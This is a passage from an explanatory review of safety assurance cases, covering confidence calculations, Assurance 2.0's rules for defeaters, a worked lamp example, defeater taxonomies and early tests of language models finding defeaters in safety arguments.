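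To use Good's measure, an assessor has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, recommends confirmation measures partly because asking this helps counter confirmation bias and can guide the search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby also use the mathematics to explain why evidence should be diverse. After many successful tests, another success is no surprise, so an assessor learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis. They don't require exact numbers, and are content for assessors to apply the ideas informally and experiment with figures to sharpen their judgement.

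### The sum of doubts

To estimate confidence in the whole case, Bloomfield and Rushby carry probabilities up from the evidence to the top claim. The more cautious of their two calculations adds up the doubts. Suppose a claim must be true if four supporting claims are all true, and an assessor puts the doubt in those four at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of these doubts, so the doubt in the first claim is at most 0.07 and confidence in it is at least 0.93.

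The other calculation multiplies the four levels of confidence, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, which gives about 0.932. The results are close because the doubts are small. Multiplication assumes that the supporting claims are independent, which they often aren't. For example, an operating system might keep programs apart in both time and memory, and a fault in its core could break both kinds of separation. Adding the doubts is valid even when the claims are dependent.

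Small doubts accumulate quickly in a large case. If every claim rests on four others and the assessor has 99% confidence in each claim at the bottom, multiplying these confidences gives 96% one level up, 85% two levels up and less than 10% four levels up. Adding up the doubts instead leaves no confidence at that level. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these generic calculations underestimate confidence, and that a larger argument may be better because its steps are smaller and easier to justify. They use the numbers to find weak areas and to compare versions of a case.

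This is a sensible use, but their method for predicting long-run safety needs more than 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and they concede that this may be hard to reach by calculation. They expect people to make the final judgement by weighing the case as a whole.

Defeaters affect these numbers only indirectly. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only for a case that is already logically sound. They take the deductive view of refuted defeaters, assessing the argument as if the defeater had never been there. While a defeater is unresolved, the probabilities of all the claims above it are meaningless, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

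### Incremental assurance

Because engineers rarely have all their evidence at once, Diemert and colleagues (2023) offer a pattern for building an eliminative argument in stages. Each inference rule specifies how much confidence a particular combination of evidence gives that a defeater is resolved: unknown, low, moderate or high.

Their simplest example is software that sorts a list. The defeater is that the software has a defect, and they plan three pieces of evidence against it: a code inspection, a set of tests and a mathematical proof. Under one rule, a satisfactory inspection and tests together give moderate confidence, since neither can rule out all defects. Under another, adding the proof gives high confidence. The proof isn't ready, so the diagram marks it as unavailable and the defeater counts as resolved with moderate confidence. The diagram thus shows readers what the engineers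 know now and what further evidence would improve the case.

The larger example draws on work that Raytheon Canada did on a safety case for air traffic control. Controllers give each aircraft an identifying code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace share one, the software might show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. Engineers ran simulations to show that the system detects duplicates in time. The simulation scripts came from real operations, but there was no analysis of whether they cover the known hazardous scenarios. Under the rules, this leaves low confidence that the simulations were broad enough. That low confidence carries up the argument, so the engineers can't resolve the original doubt about duplicate codes with high confidence.

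This improves on counting eliminated doubts because the rule specifies how much confidence the evidence justifies and why, and a reviewer can attack the rule with an undercutting defeater. The levels still depend on engineering judgement. Diemert and colleagues leave open how much residual doubt is acceptable in a rule, and they don't test whether different engineers would assign the same level to the same evidence.

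### Graydon and Holloway's tests

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety case, usually with one worked example that gives a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which measure uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's example, then changed it, keeping the original weights and formulas where possible, to see whether the answer still made sense.

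They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no example to reproduce, and the example for the third, Hobbs and Lloyd's method, was unsuitable for the test. Bloomfield and Rushby later overstated this finding when they wrote that all the methods had failed.

In six methods, good evidence could hide bad or missing evidence. One of these, by Ayoub and colleagues, scores how far the evidence is sufficient to support a claim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and favourable evidence about all of them, and the safety claim scored 0.801. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost entirely unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.765, and the method still accepted the case. Accepted safety practice would be to investigate such a result before proceeding.

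Three methods also depended heavily on how the analyst divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway treated 19 of the 21 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. Baconian probability, which was not among the twelve methods, has a similar weakness because an author can change the score by splitting one defeater into several.

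Other failures were each specific to one method. In Zhao and colleagues' method, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. Nair and colleagues' method rates a hazard log using a checklist, which includes whether a different person verified the log and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could check each other's work and get a very high rating, because their record counts as information on their competence.

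Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had good grounds to rely on these methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service, though they didn't claim that the underlying theories of probability were wrong. The published evidence for the methods was thin. It included an experiment with 31 students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggested three better tests. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but equally acceptable arguments about one system should score about the same. Systems with high scores should have fewer accidents, but this is hard to check because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

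### Later methods

Bloomfield and Rushby think the older methods failed because they measured whether an argument is sound together with how strongly to believe it. Their method checks soundness first and calculates confidence only if every defeater has been answered. This should prevent good evidence from hiding bad evidence, if someone has recorded the bad evidence as a defeater. They planned to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their software was finished.

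In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent, clear, trustworthy and properly obtained, or if the claim is an assumption that somebody can control. In their example, a machine-learning tool finds cracks in photographs as well as human experts do. One defeater is that experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person. Nobody knows whether they would, so the top claim is uncertain, however good the test results and other evidence are. The drawback is that a minor uncertainty has the same effect as a serious one, and Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real cases.

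Confidence figures may still be useful if nobody takes them at face value. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) change parts of a case and measure how much overall confidence changes. Their example is a train control system with 42 pieces of evidence. A program flagged that a fictional reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report within three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. An analyst could easily miss this in a tree of defeaters, because the same doubt affects many separate branches.

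Many practitioners distrust numerical methods, so Diemert proposes a language called Certus, in which people express belief in phrases such as "very high". Certus represents these phrases as fuzzy sets, in which something can partly belong to a category, and users write their own rules for combining them. *Certus* (2025) describes an automatic check that these rules meet Diemert's requirements for handling defeaters. For example, a credible new defeater must reduce belief in the claim it attacks, and a claim can't reach maximum belief until all its defeaters are resolved. The check addresses part of Graydon and Holloway's criticism because it rules out some implausible results in advance. Diemert also studied how stable and sensitive the calculations are and applied the language in a case study, but this work doesn't test whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

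## How Assurance 2.0 represents and resolves defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only for a case that is already logically sound, which means that every defeater has been answered. Users of Assurance 2.0 therefore need rules for deciding when they have answered a defeater and how much of the case it affects until then. Bloomfield works at City, University of London and at Adelard, the firm that developed CAE, and Rushby works at the research institute SRI International. Their organisations worked with Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas to develop Clarissa/ASCE, software for drawing and checking Assurance 2.0 cases.

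### Indefeasible confidence

A finished Assurance 2.0 case has to be indefeasible, meaning justified so well that no credible new information would change the judgement. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, took this standard from epistemology, where philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Bertrand Russell gave an example in 1912 that is awkward for this definition. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she doesn't seem to know the time.

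One repair is to require a justification that has no defeaters. Alice's justification has a defeater, because she would lose the reason for her belief if she learned that the clock had stopped. But defeaters can be misleading. Suppose a witness sees someone who looks like Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother claims that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her claim would defeat the witness's belief that Tom stole the book, except that the mother has dementia and Tom has no brother. The claim is therefore a defeater that has its own defeater, and philosophers still disagree about how to handle such chains.

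Rushby leaves that debate to them. Engineers can't be certain that a system is safe, so he asks only for a well-justified belief. He counts a case as indefeasible when no new information would make people withdraw their belief in it or, more realistically, when they can't imagine any such information. This second standard depends on the people as well as the system, since a less imaginative team will meet it sooner.

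*Assurance 2.0* allows an indefeasible case to contain known doubts if people have examined and consciously accepted them. A case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or if people know about a doubt and haven't dealt with it.

Rushby also distinguishes two ways evidence can fall short. Testing always leaves some doubt because it covers only some of the situations a system will meet, but engineers can reduce that doubt by testing more. He calls this "graduated" defeat. If they tested a different version of the software from the one they are about to install, more tests of the same kind won't help. He calls this "noetic" defeat. The criterion requires engineers to eliminate noetic defeat but only to manage graduated defeat.

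Rushby answers the objection that nobody can think of everything much as the SEI method handles incomplete lists of defeaters. The assurance case includes a claim that all the hazards have been found, supported by evidence about the method used to find them and how well it has worked in the past. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody can declare a hazard analysis perfect, which is one reason they still attach probabilities to a case they judge indefeasible.

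Another objection is that the standard invites endless trivial challenges. Rushby thinks the opposite will happen as a case matures, because its developers can use the answers they have already recorded to deal with most new objections quickly. That seems plausible for a well-documented case, though it helps little early on. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, lists "anything might be a defeater" among the drawbacks of searching for defeaters, and says that people need judgement to pick out the important ones.

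### Why the main argument is positive

An Assurance 2.0 case gives reasons why the system is safe, and its authors use defeaters to test those reasons. In the SEI method, by contrast, an author supports a claim by eliminating doubts about it.

Each step of the argument has a parent claim, the subclaims that support it and a written justification. Many steps also have a side-claim stating a condition the step depends on, for example that a list of hazards is complete. If the subclaims and side-claim are true, the parent claim must be true. Rushby insists on this because a step that only makes its conclusion likely leaves room for a defeater.

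The requirement rules out some arguments that seem natural, such as concluding that an aeroplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. But a system will respond within 10 milliseconds if its three parts, running one after another, take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, provided that passing data between them adds at most 1 millisecond, a condition that belongs in the side-claim.

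Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to show that a system is safe rather than that it is not unsafe. These conclusions are equivalent in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, which has no general rule for cancelling a double negation, so safety has to be proved directly. They considered requiring intuitionistic reasoning, but found that it would be very onerous to check. Even a positive case usually relies on a list of hazards that might be incomplete, so it amounts to a claim that its developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby settled for classical logic with an informal preference for positive arguments.

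The preference is easier to justify by the need to understand the system than by logic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its design controls them. Someone could refute a long list of doubts about a system without explaining how its parts work together to keep it safe.

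### From doubt to resolution

A defeater usually begins as a vague doubt. A developer or reviewer adds a red oval to the diagram, points it at the suspect part and writes something like "I think there is something wrong here". The suspect part can be a claim, a piece of evidence, a reasoning step or another defeater. Until someone deals with the defeater, the case is "open" and the software treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, usually including the top claim.

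Somebody then investigates the doubt. They may find nothing wrong and dismiss it, or they may refine it into a specific challenge, such as "the justification for this step is inadequate". They record the investigation as a subcase below the defeater, with its own claims, reasoning and evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater a "doubt" until it has a subcase.

An investigator who suspects a false alarm tries to refute the defeater by showing that its claim is false. They can attach a second defeater to it or to part of its subcase, or find evidence that contradicts it. The original argument then stands unchanged. The authors can keep the refuted defeater as a commentary for later readers who have the same worry, although engineers disagree about whether assessors should see it.

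If the subcase is sound and the defeater is true, the defeater is "sustained", and the authors have to change the argument or the system. Sometimes the argument only lacks an assumption, which they can add along with evidence for it. Sometimes the system itself has a flaw, and its developers might redesign it or add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during operation. After the repair, the defeater no longer applies, so the authors mark it "addressed" and record the problem and its solution. These notes can be hard to follow later because they refer to an argument that has since changed. The authors can instead rewrite the subcase to show why the defeater doesn't apply to the new version.

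Bloomfield and Rushby also let software users mark a defeater as addressed without finishing the formal refutation, because a full refutation can be tedious. They ask for a written explanation, and the strength of the refutation depends on that explanation.

The software treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, and it has no box for reviewers to tick when they have checked a step. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this design because a defeater records why a reviewer disagrees, which a missing tick doesn't. The drawback is that a step with no defeaters looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it, so a diagram with no open defeaters may not have been reviewed.

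### Residual risks

Some defeaters are true but not worth fixing. For example, engineers may have designed a spacecraft to survive two faults and have good evidence that this is enough for its mission, but a third fault is always possible. The assurance case's developers can accept such a defeater as a residual risk, with a written reason why it is tolerable.

The reason has to cover both the likelihood of the problem and the severity of its consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual risks by severity. A "significant" risk is above the threshold for concern on its own, so it must be eliminated or reduced. A "minor" risk is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. A group of minor risks is "manageable" if their number and combined severity can be kept low enough. "Negligible" risks stay below the threshold even in large numbers, as warnings about programming style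 might.

Static analysis tools, for example, often produce warnings that they can't resolve, and a person has to decide whether each one is a false alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby say that 10 such decisions might be acceptable but not 100. If each decision had a one in 1,000 chance of dismissing a real error, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of dismissing at least one real error would be about 1% for 10 decisions and nearly 10% for 100.

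If a reviewer suspects that the subclaims of a step don't imply its parent claim, the case's authors have to investigate rather than accept the doubt, because the consequences could be serious. They may accept a step whose written justification is merely unconvincing, although improving the justification would be better.

Bloomfield and Rushby leave the threshold for concern to expert review. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds that they also don't say how strong evidence must be, presumably because that depends on the system. If a doubt is significant and nobody can eliminate or mitigate it, the case has failed to establish its top claim.

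The software ignores both accepted residual risks and refuted defeaters when it assesses the claims above them. The Nimrod's fire hazard, H73, shows why this can be dangerous. While the hazard was open, a defeater based on it would have kept the safety claim unsupported. Once the project team had rated the hazard "Tolerable", they could have recorded it as a residual risk, and it would no longer have counted against the claim.

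### Exploratory and exact defeaters

The defeaters described so far are exploratory, which means that each challenges some part of the case but doesn't have to contradict it precisely. "The tests used old software" challenges the claim "the software works", but both statements could be true. Exploratory defeaters are temporary, because the authors have to refute or accept each one before the case is complete.

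An exact defeater is the precise negation of a claim, and it forms a permanent step in the main argument. For example, to show that a program generates no runtime exceptions (errors that interrupt a running program), an author can attach the exact defeater "the program may generate runtime exceptions". If static analysis proves the defeater false, the original claim is true.

An exact defeater must point at a claim or another defeater, and its target can't have supporting arguments. The software ignores any that exist while the exact defeater is in place. Because authors write claims in ordinary language, the software can't tell whether one sentence negates another. The author selects a setting to indicate that it does, and a mistake in this setting would make the logic wrong without any visible error.

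Exact defeaters let people use eliminative argumentation within Assurance 2.0. An author can attach "the system is unsafe" to the top claim and try to refute every reason why it might be true. Other authors can omit exact defeaters, or use them only where a negative argument is easier. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers struggling to justify a claim try arguing for its negation, since they may discover what they have misunderstood.

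A counter-case is a full assurance case for the negation of the top claim, with its own argument and evidence that the system is not safe. An exact defeater is a single negated claim that the author hopes to refute, whereas people building a counter-case try to make the strongest argument they can against the system. Any of their objections that survive scrutiny become defeaters for the original case. *Assurance 2.0* recommends counter-cases as a systematic way to search for defeaters, as does *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a later paper on checking cases by computer.

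Authors also need to avoid pointless chains of negation. If the claim is "the light works" and the first defeater is "the light doesn't work", a second defeater of "it is false that the light doesn't work" only restates the claim. A second defeater is useful when it raises a different concern, usually by attacking a particular claim in the first defeater's subcase.

### True, false and unsupported

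While defeaters are active, people need to know which parts of the case they can still rely on. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied similar problems under the name of defeasible reasoning, which aims to work out what to believe when information conflicts. A standard example starts with the premises that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and then adds that Tweety is a penguin. Bloomfield and Rushby only want to know which claims a conflict affects, and don't want to draw any conclusion from a case that still contains one, so they decided that such theories didn't suit their purpose.

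Every claim has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the argument doesn't settle the question. The values start at the bottom of the diagram and pass upwards according to the rules in this table.

| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption with a written justification | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |
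| Claim about what the evidence measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
| Parent claim of an "and" step | True if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Parent claim of an "or" step | True if the side-claim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
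| Claim affected by an exploratory defeater | Keeps its value if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an exact defeater | False if the defeater is true, true if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |

Assurance 2.0's rules for evidence separate what engineers observed from what they conclude. For example, "the tests ran every line of code" is a measurement, and "the program contains no unreachable code" is a conclusion from it. A reviewer might accept the measurement but challenge the conclusion. Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures to judge the conclusion.

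An exploratory defeater that is true makes the affected claim unsupported, not false. If a reviewer shows that a test record belongs to a different bulb, the bulb in the light may still work. A defeater that nobody has investigated has the same effect, however much evidence supports the claim. This is close to the strict view Diemert describes, in which any unresolved defeater completely defeats a claim.

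As a result, a reader who sees an unsupported claim has to look at the defeater to find out what to do next. If the defeater is also unsupported, somebody needs to finish investigating it. If it is true, somebody needs to repair the argument or the system.

The software applies these rules without analyzing what the claims mean. It treats every defeater as damaging to whatever it targets, so an irrelevant objection can block a whole case until somebody refutes it or marks it as addressed. This choice is cautious and leaves people to judge whether an objection matters.

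### Why "false" does not pass upwards

If all the subclaims of an "and" step are true, the parent claim is true. The rules don't allow concluding that the parent claim is false because one of the subclaims is false. That would be denying the antecedent, like concluding that Marie isn't in France because she isn't in Paris.

Suppose the subclaim is "the software has no faults" and the parent claim is "the software will not fail in service". The subclaim implies the parent claim, because software fails only when it runs into a fault. If testers find a fault, the subclaim is false and the argument no longer supports the parent claim. The parent claim could still be true, however, because the fault might lie in a function that nobody will ever use.

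Passing "false" upwards would, however, be correct when the parent claim and the subclaims are equivalent, so that each implies the other. The software can't detect equivalence between sentences in ordinary language, so Bloomfield and colleagues tell authors to use an exact defeater in such cases. A claim can therefore become false only through evidence that strongly contradicts it or through an exact defeater that is true.

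### "And" in positive arguments, "or" in negative ones

A positive argument normally needs all its subclaims. The light works if the bulb works and the switch works and the wiring works. A negative argument needs only one, since the light is faulty if the bulb is faulty or the switch is faulty or the wiring is faulty. This follows from a rule of logic named after Augustus De Morgan:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

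The rule only shows how to negate the list of conditions. The author still has to show that the light needs all three. Otherwise, the negative argument commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

A positive argument usually doesn't need "or", even when it seems to. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough to keep it safe. An author has to show that the system is safe with A alone, with B alone and with both, because nobody knows in advance which subsystem will still be working when the system needs it, and the two might interfere with each other. These three subclaims are joined by "and", so it isn't enough to support the safety claim with "A works or B works" and then argue only about A. In the negative version, the system is unsafe if any one of the three arrangements is unsafe.

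In Assurance 2.0, the only use found so far for "or" in a positive argument is in a reusable template. For example, a template might establish that a bulb will last by showing either that it is an LED or that the rated life on its label is long enough. Someone applying the template to a particular bulb completes the branch that fits. The software makes authors choose "and" or "or" explicitly, so that reviewers can see and question the choice.

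### The lamp example, node by node

Bloomfield and colleagues demonstrate the rules with their newly installed light. The top claim, that the light is OK, rests on the three subclaims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and on a side-claim that these are the only cases to consider. They suppose all four are true, which makes the top claim true.

A reviewer now raises the doubt about future failure by attaching an exploratory defeater, "the three cases are insufficient", to the side-claim. An "or" step divides the defeater into three possibilities, one for each part.

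The electrician can answer the worry about the bulb. An exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", points at the claim that the bulb is OK now but will wear out. Another "or" step, the template for long-lasting bulbs, is below it, and the evidence shows that this bulb is an LED. Nobody has looked into how long the switch or the wiring will last. The table lists the values from the evidence upwards.

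| Node | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is an LED | True | The evidence shows it |
| The bulb's label promises 10,000 hours | Unsupported | The electrician doesn't use this branch |
| Exact defeater: the bulb has a long life | True | One branch of an "or" step is enough |
| The bulb is OK now but will wear out | False | The exact defeater is true |
| The switch is OK now but may soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
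| The wiring is OK now but may soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| Exploratory defeater: the three cases are insufficient | Unsupported | None of the three possibilities is true |
| Side-claim: these are the only cases to consider | Unsupported | The exploratory defeater isn't false |
| The bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK | True | The original evidence still stands |
| Top claim: the light is OK | Unsupported | The side-claim is unsupported |

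The new objection doesn't affect the evidence that each part works today, and those three claims stay true. But the top claim is now unsupported because the argument no longer shows that working today is enough.

One step depends on the wording of two claims. "The bulb has a long life" isn't quite the negation of "the bulb is OK now but will wear out", because both are false if the bulb is already broken. Bloomfield and colleagues say the author should justify the step, perhaps by refining the claims. The software would accept the step with or without a justification.

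Suppose the electrician now proves that the switch and the wiring will last for decades, so all three possibilities are false. Under the rules in the table, an "or" step with no true subclaims is unsupported rather than false. The exploratory defeater therefore remains active and the top claim remains unsupported, even though most people would say that the reviewer's objection has failed. The same happens when an eliminative argument starts from the exact defeater "the light is faulty" and refutes a faulty bulb, a faulty switch and faulty wiring one by one.

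The missing premise is that the list of possibilities is complete, which an eliminative argument also needs under the SEI method. The rules provide no way to use this premise in an "or" step. An author can get around this by attaching an exact defeater, "the three cases are sufficient", to the objection and arguing for it with an "and" step, but this turns the negative argument back into a positive one. The author can also manually mark the exploratory defeater as addressed.

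### The repaired case

In practice, nobody would build such an elaborate subcase for the light. Bloomfield and colleagues say that once the reviewer had thought of future failure, a single assumption, "the light could fail in the near future", would be enough to sustain the defeater. The case's authors would then revise it.

They first add a step that states the fuller definition of "OK", then split the argument into one branch about the present and one about the future.

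- Top claim: The light is OK.
  - More precise claim: The light works now and will keep working for the specified time and pattern of use.
    - Present: The light works now.
      - The bulb works now.
      - The switch works now.
      - The wiring works now.
    - Future: The light will keep working for the specified time.
      - The bulb will last, because it is an LED.
      - The switch will last.
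      - The wiring will last.

The future branch adapts the reviewer's subcase by restating each possible failure as a positive claim that the part will last and changing "or" to "and". The authors mark the original defeater as addressed and record what it led them to change. The top claim still isn't established because they need evidence about the switch and the wiring, but the diagram now shows these gaps.

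The example also shows that resolving a defeater does not require refuting it. The reviewer was right, and the case became stronger without any change to the light.

### Translation into answer set programming

The rules are simple enough to program directly. Bloomfield and colleagues also translate them into answer set programming, using a system called s(CASP). In this form of logic programming, people write facts and if-then rules, and a computer works out what follows.

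Answer set programming suits the three values because it has two kinds of negation. "Strict" negation means the program has proved a statement false, and "weak" negation means only that it hasn't proved the statement true. A claim is true if the program proves it and false if the program proves its strict negation. If it proves neither, the claim is unsupported.

When people apply the rules by hand, they can first work out the values without the exploratory defeaters and then apply the defeaters' effects. The translation combines these passes by adding an extra condition to the rule for each challenged claim, which is that the program has proved the defeater false. In words, the main rules for the original light would be:

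- The light is OK if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK and these are the only cases to consider.
- These are the only cases to consider if the supporting argument holds and "the three cases are insufficient" is proved false.
- "The bulb will wear out" is proved false if the bulb has a long life.
- The bulb has a long life if it is an LED.

Given that the bulb is an LED, the program can prove that the bulb has a long life and won't wear out. It can't disprove "the three cases are insufficient", so it can't prove that the light is OK, which matches the result in the table.

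The translation is useful mainly because it makes other automatic checks possible. According to the project's web page, *Assurance 2.0*, Clarissa can use a language model to turn claims into logical statements and then use s(CASP) to look for inconsistencies and missing parts. Unlike the rules for passing values upwards, these checks use some of the claims' meaning, but they depend on the language model translating the claims correctly.

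### The GSN dialectic extension

GSN's dialectic extension serves much the same purpose. A challenge in GSN is a special kind of arrow that can point at a box or at another arrow, so a reviewer can directly challenge the link between a claim and its support. In Assurance 2.0, the reasoning step has its own box, and the reviewer would point a defeater at that.

GSN doesn't formally distinguish exploratory from exact defeaters, though authors can achieve similar effects informally. It also has no "unsupported" value. A large X marks a claim or link that a challenge has defeated. The standard describes the effect on the rest of the argument as "a matter for expert judgement" and says that authors will usually restructure the argument at that point. It also allows them to omit the challenges from the final version.

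Bloomfield and colleagues think their approach balances usefulness and rigour better. The difference hardly matters for a small case such as the light, because a competent reader can see that a doubt about the side-claim affects the top claim. In a case with thousands of nodes and several layers of defeaters, a person could easily lose track of which claims a challenge affects, and fixed rules would help. Expert judgement is better when a defeater is trivial or when all the branches of an "or" step are false, because an expert can draw conclusions that the rules block.

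### What the software can do

Bloomfield and colleagues published the full set of rules in May 2024 and noted that Clarissa/ASCE did not yet support refutational reasoning, which determines when a claim is false. The software therefore could not have carried out the bulb step in the lamp example.

Other descriptions are harder to interpret. In a companion report from the same month and again in their September 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby say that a "validity plugin" can evaluate an argument that contains defeaters and show which are refuted and which are still active. The statements are compatible if the plugin relies on people to mark defeaters as addressed, but the reports don't explain how they fit together.

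*ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3 and next generation* describes a version of Adelard's commercial tool in which users can add defeaters, respond to them, mark them as addressed, and hide or show them. This version also supports challenges in GSN. The announcement doesn't mention any automatic calculation of their effects.

In September 2026, the project's web page listed tools for logical assessment, defeaters and residual doubts but didn't mention refutational reasoning, so there is no clear public confirmation that the software now applies the complete rules. Authors can still follow the rules by hand, and *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a test for a completed case that they can apply without special software. Every branch must end in evidence, an assumption, a residual risk or a reference to another completed case, and the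 only unrefuted defeaters must be those the authors have accepted as residual risks.

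## How defeaters are found, judged and recorded

Assurance 2.0 and the SEI method can deal only with defeaters that somebody has raised, so both depend on how people search for defeaters and how well they pick out the important ones.

### Searching by hand

Usually, experienced engineers find defeaters by reading the argument and asking what could be wrong with it. Viger, Joyce and colleagues tried this on a system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN (*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, 2025). If the particle beams become unstable, the system has to remove them within 400 microseconds, before they damage the machine. Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student spent about three months writing an eliminative argument about the system from 12 public documents. CERN's experts confirmed all the defeaters the team had identified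 and added only a handful.

That is a good result for outsiders, although the firm had audited parts of the system years earlier. It is weaker evidence that the list was nearly complete, because people who have just read a long list of doubts may struggle to think of others.

A checklist makes the search for defeaters depend less on who does it. An engineer can make one by negating each clause of a safety standard, much as engineers at the software company QNX invert the questions they ask about a product. The 71 objectives of DO-178C would give 71 defeaters. But a team that has followed the standard already has answers to most of them, and the list contains nothing specific to the team's own system. Bloomfield used inverted clauses as his example when he warned that anything might be a defeater.

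Critical questions are more selective. Philosophers who study everyday argument have identified common patterns of reasoning, called argument schemes, and listed the questions to ask before accepting each one. In 2012, Yuan and Kelly proposed using these to review safety arguments. For example, if an argument relies on an expert's opinion, the reviewer asks whether the expert knows the right field, what the expert examined and whether other experts agree. Asking what QinetiQ had examined would have exposed the weakness of its approval of the Nimrod safety case, since it had not read BAE Systems' reports. If an argument relies on a sample, the reviewer asks whether the sample is typical, which is one of the doubts left open in the keypad argument.

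These questions help people find gaps in reasoning, but are less useful for facts about a particular machine, such as the effect of strong wind on a drone's battery.

### A taxonomy from published cases

For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) looked for defeaters in papers published between 2004 and 2024. Few safety cases are public, and many of the papers they found contained part of a case but no defeaters. They were left with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on small drones. Two researchers labelled the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories. The examples in the table are all about drones.

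| Category | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The reasoning contains a fallacy | "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly" assumes what it should prove |
| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those the argument assumes | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests are unreliable or incomplete | Tests of the maximum safe wind speed left out turbulent wind |
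| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent | Nobody required the drone's diagnostics to check its communications |
| Structural | The design has a weakness | A short circuit damages the transmitter and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Somebody attacks the system | Somebody jams the drone's communications |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is incomplete, or conditions vary at random | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

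The logical category includes 18 fallacies from an earlier taxonomy by Greenwell and colleagues. One example is concluding that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. People reasoned the same way about the Nimrod after it had flown for 30 years.

The SEI method's three kinds of defeater help a reviewer decide which part of an argument to examine, and the taxonomy adds suggestions about what might be wrong with it. The taxonomy's categories overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge. Wind, for instance, appears in three. The overlap matters little when the taxonomy is used as a checklist, but it would matter to anyone who counted the defeaters in each category to show that a search was thorough. One type of uncertainty defeater, an unforeseen phenomenon that nobody has identified, is another form of the catch-all doubt.

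Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories might discourage people from thinking of new kinds of defeater. They left user testing of the taxonomy to future studies, so nobody yet knows whether it helps people find more or better defeaters.

### The first tests of language models

Searching for defeaters by hand is slow when a case is large. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* was an early proposal to use language models for this search, in the hope of finding defeaters that engineers miss.

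The first experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. Their designs are still worth examining because it is hard to decide what counts as success.

*CoDefeater* (2024), an earlier paper by Gohar's group, describes a test of how well GPT-3.5 finds defeaters in the CERN argument and a drone case. The CERN test covered 58 propositions, and people judged whether the model's answers matched the human list of defeaters completely, partly or not at all. The model completely identified more than half of the listed defeaters, but did worse when a defeater depended on an unstated assumption. It also produced five new defeaters.

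Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues first tested GPT-4 Turbo on the rules of eliminative argumentation. Two researchers marked its answers to 22 questions on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model could therefore explain the notation and make up simple examples, but the questions didn't cover finding faults in real arguments.

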